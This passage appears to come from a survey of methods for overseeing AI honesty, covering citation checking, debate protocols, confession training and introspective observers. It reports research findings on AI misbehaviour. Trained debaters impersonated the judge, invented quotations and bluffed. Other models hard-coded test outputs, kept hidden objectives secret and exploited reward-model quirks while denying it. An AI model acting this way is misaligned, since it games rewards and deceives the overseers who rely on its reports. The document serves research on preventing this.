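For claims about the world, the checkable evidence is usually a passage from a source. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-3 search the web, collect extracts and write an answer that cited them. People then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used their preferences to train a reward model. Because the raters had the extracts, they didn't have to research each question themselves. Judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and raters agree about it more often.

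DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*) divided the checking between software and people. The software made every quotation match its source word for word, and people judged whether the quotation supported the answer. (Some debate experiments similarly mark matching quotations as verified.) Raters found 80% of answers to a set of short factual questions plausible and supported, and 67% of answers to questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest, the figures for the rest rose above 90% and 80%.

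A genuine quotation can still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages this, because few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the true answer is hard to support with a quotation.

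Selective quotation can also mislead. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expect this problem to get worse with more capable models.

### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

An overseer can test automatically whether a link works, but a person or a model has to read the page to tell whether it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured both in research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported between 39% and 77% of the claims attached to them, according to a language-model judge calibrated against human review. The judge counted facts missing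 from the page as unsupported.

More searching made the models' citations less reliable. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page.

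Biomedical citations show the same gap. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), nearly all the papers that three models cited existed, but many of the clinical-trial numbers that one of the models gave did not. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. With a different model as judge, the share pointing to the wrong paper was 11%.

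Results vary with the systems and the judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which between 78% and 94% of citations supported their claims. But on any of these figures, a working link is poor evidence that a citation supports its claim. Suppose an overseer checked only the links, and unsupported citations had working links 94% of the time. Even if a model lost 9 points for each dead link and gained only 1 for each working link, an unsupported citation would still gain it 0.94 − 9 × 0.06 = 0.4 points on average.

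Recent training methods therefore score support as well. In *DR Tulu* (2025), one part of the citation reward is the share of citations that match a retrieved passage. For the other part, a language model rates each cited claim as fully supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or not supported (0). *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights support at 0.6 and format at 0.4, so a report with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still score 0.4. Its judge may also rate a statement "partially supported" when a small part of it contradicts the source.

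*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for citations that connect to one another. To say where the designer of the old Tay Bridge went to school, for example, an agent would have to name the designer, cite a source for that, cite another for his school, and connect the two. Agents trained with both this reward and one for correct answers consistently outperformed agents rewarded only for correct answers, and they took fewer shortcuts.

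Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may not have used it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When they added four words from that answer to an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage. Planted words moved the citation for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, one in eleven on a third, and 3% of claims on a set drawn from the wider web. Three search agents trained to answer correctly were no better at resisting this than the model they started from, though the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points. These results measure how easily planted text can move a citation, and the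 error rate in ordinary use may be different.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for the final answer took a related shortcut. They retrieved evidence, then ignored it and guessed from memory. To prevent this, the paper makes faithfulness to the evidence a condition of the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead adds a faithfulness score to the reward for a right answer.

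A complete check would trace each claim to its citation and the cited passage, then assess the source's reliability. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark covered all of these steps as of August 2026. One obstacle is the effort that checking takes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence and that checking it must take little enough effort to be done at scale.

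### Claims that have no certificate

Certificates establish less for some kinds of claim than for others, and for some there are none.

| Claim | Certificate | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This program is wrong | An input on which it fails | Whether the expected output is right |
| This program is always right | A machine-checked proof | Whether the proof covers what the user wanted |
| A source reports this fact | An exact quotation | Whether the source is reliable and the quotation fair |
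| This will probably happen | None until the outcome is known | Whether the stated probability was sound |
| This is the better design | Reasons, but no conclusive test | How to weigh them |
| I chose this answer because of X | None at present | Whether X played any part |

A patient might ask a model whether she is likely to be walking normally a month after a knee operation. The model might have good grounds for putting the chance at 80%, but no source that gives this figure for her. If training doesn't reward forecasts, the model gets the most reward by filling its answer with quotations about average recovery times, even though none of them answers her question.

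Some plain facts have the same problem. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which no short quotation can establish, although a list of every president's occupations would. People also know things they cannot justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognizing a face, which is easy to do but hard to explain.

A model's account of its own reasons is even harder to check, because an argument can be valid without being the one the model used. Kim and Lee's translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if its reasoning is entirely different. That standard is enough for checking a sum, but not for finding out why a model turned down a loan application. Planting words in a passage, as Khan and Bhuyan did, can catch some false reports about which source a model used, but it cannot confirm that a report is true.

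Supporters of certificates can reply that the rule needn't ban such claims. The model could label them, for example with "this is my judgment, and I have no source for it", and receive the same reward as for silence. The patient would get her forecast and know that it was the model's unsourced judgment. Even without knowing anything about knees, the overseer could check part of the label by looking for an attached source. It is also easier for the model to report correctly that it has attached no evidence than to report correctly that nobody can confirm the claim.

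*DR Tulu* already makes an exception of this sort, though without a label. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it doesn't, the claim gets the same support score as a fully supported one. The model therefore doesn't have to cite the obvious, but *u* is also positive for any claim the judge exempts, so a model could gain by making doubtful claims sound like common knowledge.

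Giving a labeled claim the same reward as silence avoids that incentive, but it doesn't train the model on what the claim says. The model could tell the patient 80% or 20% and get the same reward. Trainers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, as long as they have enough of them and the wait is short, but they cannot score claims that never resolve. For negative claims like the one about presidents, Menick and colleagues suggest having an opposing model search for a counterexample. If it fails to find a president who was an AI researcher, the claim stands.

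## The case for using an opposing model to extend what can be checked

Some researchers would train models against an opposing model so that an overseer can check more claims. A claim that is too large to check as a whole may depend on one step that the overseer could check in a minute, and the opposing model can learn to point to that step if it is rewarded for exposing the first model's mistakes. For example, if the first model claimed that no president had been an AI researcher and the opposing model named one who had, the overseer would need to check only one biography.

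Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a zero-sum debate game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a claim it considers false. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

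### Narrowing a large claim to a small one

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, the first model, claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has time to test one number but not a thousand.

Alice has to split her total, so she claims that 95 of the primes are below 500 and 74 are above. The judge confirms that 95 and 74 add up to 169. Bob, the second model, accepts the 95 and challenges the 74. Alice splits that figure into 38 primes between 500 and 750 and 36 above 750, and Bob challenges the 38. Each split halves the range in dispute, so after about ten splits only the number 713 is left, and Alice has to claim it is prime. Bob replies that 713 is 23 × 31, and the judge checks the multiplication.

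If Alice had given the right total and the right figure at each split, every path Bob could choose would have ended at a number she had classified correctly, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

Debates in words can narrow in the same way. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can now check how long an expedited passport takes instead of comparing the two holidays as a whole.

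Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can solve problems in the class P. If a model supplies a certificate, the judge can also settle problems in NP, such as whether a huge Sudoku has a solution. Debate between perfect players extends this to PSPACE, which includes counting problems and perfect play in many board games. Real models don't play perfectly, so this is only an analogy, but it shows why debate might work for claims for which a model has no certificate. For example, Alice could claim that a program is always right and win if Bob finds no input on which it fails, though her reward would then be only as reliable as Bob's search.

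"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of each image, and with random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could leave its claim open.

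Neither player could lie about the pixels, and debate needs some evidence of this kind. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. What the driver on the Tay Bridge felt is similarly unavailable. For questions that debate can't settle, they propose that the judge reward a model for admitting ignorance if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If that argument is too easy to win, models will plead ignorance about everything. The overseer would notice this, but it might miss cases where a model should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to show it.

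### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described what can happen when a debater doesn't know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano had run debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a trick that worked. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later. The new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued, which exposed inconsistent answers.

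They found no rule that stopped what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false. It contains a few flawed steps, but neither debater knows where they are.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is not prime. A quick test shows this without finding any factors, which is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one half of this argument is false but can't tell which. If the debate continues with a randomly chosen part, the dishonest debater will usually end up defending a true statement. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But as far as they could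 tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these were hard to distinguish from honest ones.

The judge can't side with a debater just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is right. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

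A dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where it goes wrong. It starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a supporting claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer were wrong. It then argues for that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either arrived at something true or collected enough false premises to support almost any conclusion.

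The result for PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust little beyond what the debaters have the resources to verify. That excludes much of what experts know, because an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check step by step.

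### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs. They first published the protocol in 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in how the main theorem defined stable arguments. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the original claim is true.
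2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice states whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right, and chooses a subclaim to examine next.
5. They repeat this until the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice gains if she correctly identifies the direction in which Bob's estimates are inconsistent. The last round compares Bob's estimate with the human judgment. Bob loses whatever Alice gains in these rounds.

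Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides its possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance while maintaining that one of them must be false. The range Alice picks probably contains no factor, in which case Bob's estimate for it is off by 0.1. If she divides that range in the same way, his next estimates are off by about 0.01. Her gains depend on the size of his errors, so they are very small.

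However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on many of its steps. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the conclusion, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies. If these are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1/100 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

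An honest Bob can, on average, avoid losing to false arguments, stable or not, using about as much computation as Alice. The protocol also rejects unstable true arguments, because it can't tell them apart from unstable false ones. For a large piece of software, Alice would need enough tests that her argument would still hold if any one of them were in doubt.

The theorem also guarantees Alice an average reward of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for honest play, where *d* is the number of rounds after the first estimate. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1/4,096. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that, or they would hide the difference between honest and dishonest play. The theorem's bound on his computing effort grows with the inverse square of the allowed error and exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round.

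*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler choice. After Alice splits her claim, Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to examine, using a random draw weighted by the argument's structure.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick will land on a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she claims support from only 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out. In either case, he doesn't need to know where the error is.

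The new protocol protects against false arguments on every question, whereas the prover-estimator protocol does so on average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy in the new protocol whatever the opponent does, while Bob's winning strategy in the prover-estimator protocol may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on a given question if it treats human judgments as a black box. Debates of this kind therefore can't establish true claims whose only supporting arguments are fragile, unless researchers make further assumptions about human judgment.

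How much human checking this saves depends on how accurate the judge is. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, one run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64, so about 300 runs, each needing one human judgment, catch it 99% of the time. If each claim split into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments. But the theory assumes the judgments are correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who makes mistakes, and points out that each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true statements, a true claim would survive 300 checks only about 5% of the time. A rule that allowed some failed checks would have to distinguish true claims, which fail 1% of their checks, from false ones that might fail only 2.5%.

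These theorems concern which strategies win, but training may not find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters that have to learn from the judge's verdicts what it accepts. The paper shows that on some problems, each wrong verdict can lead to several wrong answers.

### Experiments with debating models

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge chose between the answers without seeing the story. The models could quote from the story. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text and unverified if it didn't, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

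| What the judge saw | Human judges right | Model judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models arguing for different answers | 88% | 76% |

Researchers call the single-model arrangement "consultancy". The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but rose as debaters did. This supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without the marks showing which quotations are verified, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

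The judges in that experiment lacked information that the debaters had, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing them the right passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant argued for. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

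People may benefit more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Debate did correct mistaken beliefs, but judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

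Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. It could see the whole problem, so neither copy had hidden information to reveal.

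Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Letting the models answer each other's arguments produced no gain beyond that from the critic's first statement.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge took the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarized it, and it checked solutions much less often than it did without a critic. The experiment can't separate the effects of these conditions from each other or from the models' general ability, because it had only five pairs and both conditions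 failed in the same two. But an overseer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

### Training against a critic

These experiments used models without further training or selected their best arguments, but debate is meant to supply a reward for training. Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout training, so the model had ample opportunity to learn its weaknesses.

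The same model wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes were for Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison without debate, the judge read only Alice's solution. In both runs, the researchers used the right answers only to measure results. A third run rewarded correct answers directly and showed roughly how much improvement was possible.

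| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. That gain is small in absolute terms, and debate's effect as training continued matters more. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the right answers much better than without one, and Alice stayed near her highest accuracy. This stability is valuable for claims an overseer can't check, because without right answers nobody would know when to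 stop training before accuracy fell.

The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though Bob may need more than that to explain a subtle error. The researchers think models trained by debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

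Even within the limit, Bob did not behave as the researchers wanted. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but he earned more by objecting and later rarely conceded. Some of his objections identified steps Alice had skipped, and others quibbled over the problem's wording.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and restricting it to short replies. Bob now relied mainly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy back close to the level reached with the stronger judge, but her replies used capital letters, bold text and accusations against Bob. A critic also makes claims, and if the judge can't check them, training can reward them for being persuasive, just as it does with Alice's.

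Honest criticism can also be hard to learn. Bob learned to judge accurately whether Alice was right when the researchers rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy.

### Where no one has the answer

The two 2026 experiments on mathematics, code and logic used tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues didn't use the answers in their main training, which is an advantage over the prover-verifier games, but they needed the answers to measure whether a word limit kept the judge's verdicts accurate. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer.

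Mathematics suits debate because a dispute can come down to one step, such as whether 713 is prime. The patient with the knee operation wants a forecast, which a model might base on what it learned from thousands of cases. Bob can challenge its use of a particular study, but no single step decides whether 80% is right. Scoring such debates by who wins would also encourage overconfidence. In Barnes and Christiano's example, an honest debater gives a claim a 98% probability and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. The dishonest one looks better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano would instead score the probabilities, which again requires judging whether the claim was true.

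### True statements that still mislead

An opposing model can help with one weakness of certificates, which is that a model can mislead with genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies where human judges chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The consultant often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it. An opposing debater can supply the missing passage. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies. When they were wrong in debates, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

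That remedy works for evidence about the question under debate, because a debater who produces it is more likely to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) points out that a debater can also influence what the judge learns about other matters. In the paper's example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this has plenty of true evidence. That debater could select or order the evidence to hint at neglected maintenance. The verdict would be correct and every statement would survive checking, but the judge might also come to believe that someone had neglected the bridge.

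Their theorem concerns how much a debate reveals about such a hidden matter. In it, a debater slightly biases each probability it reports, by too little for its opponent to challenge any single one successfully. Over many rounds, these biases can reveal a substantial amount while barely affecting the verdict. The theorem does not show that the judge comes to believe something false, since the hint about maintenance might be true.

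Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a series of reports that all lean the same way. Averaging over 100 reports can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest detectable in a single report, but it requires more work from the judge. The method covers numerical reports that the judge can compare with a correct value, but not the choice of which true facts to mention first, since that choice has no correct value.

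Barnes and Christiano had encountered a related trick, in which each claim was correct but the claims together were misleading. Their rules let the honest debater shift the debate to whether the claims supported the answer. In the bridge example, the bridge is unsafe and the claims support that answer, so Bob gains nothing by correcting a misleading impression about its maintenance. The overseer could hold a second debate about who was to blame, but would first have to notice that the first debate had suggested an answer to that question.

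## The case for training honesty on checkable claims and relying on it to carry over

Error penalties, certificates and debates all depend on the overseer having something to check, and there is nothing to check for a claim about what the driver on the Tay Bridge felt. Some researchers would therefore train models to be honest on questions where the overseer knows the truth, and rely on the habit carrying over to questions where the overseer does not.

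On this view, the model doesn't need to learn which claims the overseer can check. It says what it believes, with as much confidence as it has, whether the claim is about a date or what a dead man felt. A trainer might even prefer the model not to know which claims can be checked, because a model that can tell them apart can treat them differently.

One reason to expect some carry-over is that rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, since a model gets the most reward on average by giving its best guess. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If a perfect video review later checks every call and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, his best policy is to follow the linesmen, although he will occasionally be wrong.

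Models also carry other lessons from easy questions to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy examples improved performance on hard questions 70% to 100% as much as training on hard examples did. It suggests this is because easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. The benefit may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training ones.

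### Rewarding a confession separately

A model often loses reward by admitting a fault. Suppose a model earns 1 point on a coding task if its program passes the tests, and it gets the program to pass by copying the expected outputs into it. If the overseer takes the point away when the model admits this, training teaches the model to keep quiet.

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) by training models to write a confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, separately from the task score. If an honest confession earned a second point in the coding example, a model that cheated would earn 2 points by admitting it and 1 by denying it.

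Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, report that the confessions missed little of the models' misbehavior. The experimenters could measure this only because they knew when a model had misbehaved. The overseer also has to judge whether a confession is honest before rewarding it, so honesty about faults it can't detect would have to carry over from honesty about faults it can. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes confessions as aimed at a narrow class of behaviors that the trainers choose in advance, which suggests that the tests were fairly close to the training.

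### From factual errors to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether honesty carries over much further. They made 770 short conversations from 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In half, the assistant answers correctly and, when asked whether the answer was true, says yes. In the other half, it answers wrongly and then admits it. Fine-tuning on these conversations taught GPT-4.1 to make occasional mistakes and admit them.

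The researchers then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one task, a user asks for flights for a group of conference visitors, and the model has instructions to book only American Airlines, even though that airline's flights cost far more.

When the researchers asked about hidden objectives, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it when it had one, and claimed one at most 1% of the time when it didn't. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. On three of the four tasks, this held even when the researchers gave the model an innocent decoy objective to cite instead. The fine-tuned model still completed its hidden objectives about as often as before the training.

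The carry-over seems to depend more on what the model believes than on what is true. Li and colleagues collected difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to say, correctly, that this answer was false, the effect on hidden objectives largely disappeared. When they trained it to say the answer was true, which it apparently believed, much of the effect came back. A trainer who wants honesty to carry over should choose questions the model can answer, because a correct label on a question it gets wrong trains it to say something it doesn't believe.

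The effect also shrank sharply when the model trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written for it. The full effect apparently required the model to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them.

This test was very different from the training data in subject and format. But the experimenters took the objectives from existing test sets and put them in the prompt, so they knew the truth and the model only had to repeat what it could read. Some of the admissions may also have been disobedience. The order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, and the training had lowered the rate at which the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience was the main cause.

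### Dishonesty that comes from training

Dietz and colleagues tested misbehavior that had been trained into a model rather than written in its prompt. Other researchers had trained the model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, for example by mentioning a country's population where it was irrelevant, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights that are active only when the model reviews a finished response, and trained them on reviews of other kinds of misconduct, such as fabricated statistics.

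When training left out every topic related to exploiting rewards, the reviewer flagged 96% of the responses that exploited the quirks and cleared 96% of those that didn't. Without the extra weights, the model admitted nothing. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 46% of the exploiting responses, so about half of the exploitation was not apparent from the text alone. The experimenters again knew the truth because the quirks were built into the model. They trained each version once and reported results from the best of two to four ways of asking.

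Chinese models trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are a more natural case. They often state falsehoods about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on these topics and compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Fine-tuning on honesty examples about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers, though no method eliminated the false ones.

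It is less clear that honesty is what carried over. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* used the same 90 questions to test models after training them on an unrelated task. The training changed the models' answers in the same way whether the training labels were true or false. To show that the honesty of the training examples causes the effect, an experimenter therefore needs to show that matching dishonest examples don't produce it. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared labels that followed the model's beliefs with labels that contradicted them.

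A further problem is that models trained to lie may no longer believe the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of such models and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They point out that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. In either case, getting it to say "blue" again would not be a return to honesty.

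### Training a model to describe itself

An honest model can still be wrong about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the predictions with measured behavior. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its own behavior just as well (0.28). The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general, though they predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for other AI agents.

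*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tries to train the missing self-knowledge, using the fact that a trainer can check many claims about a model's behavior by running the model. If the model claims that it would have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion, the trainer can delete the opinion and ask again. This can refute some false accounts of the model's reasons, though it does not prove what those reasons were.

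The method adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but speaks in a separate role and answers questions about the assistant. It first learned to predict the assistant's replies and to infer hidden instructions, such as one to talk like a pirate, from the resulting replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting how a change to the prompt would change the assistant's behavior.

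The tests covered behaviors that the training did not target, including yielding to the user's ethical views, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. The score below is the chance that a method rates a random case of bad behavior as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer | 0.907 |
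| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Having a more capable outside model read the conversation | 0.828 |
| Decoding the assistant's internal activations into text | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

The experimenters knew the right label in every case, for example by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the pressure. Some tests were small, and the one on cheating had only 40 cases. Reasoning before answering lowered the observer's score to 0.823, even after reinforcement learning meant to teach it to reason.

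Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. But the outside model in the table scored 0.828 without this training, so the gap probably overstates the benefit.

These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who asked models to forecast their own behavior, whereas the observer was trained for its task and looked back at finished conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' behavior, they saw only narrow gains, and the fine-tuning changed the behavior the models were learning to predict.

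Training the observer also affected the assistant. When the researchers questioned the new assistant directly, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They don't know whether it had learned to report on itself more accurately or had started to behave in ways that were easier to detect. They advise against using the observer's reports to reward the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. This limits the observer to auditing, so a trainer still needs a way to make the assistant honest.

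### Two models that look the same in training

The main objection to relying on carry-over comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners can see inside the vault only through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, so it must in some sense represent what is happening in the vault, including any tampering with the camera.

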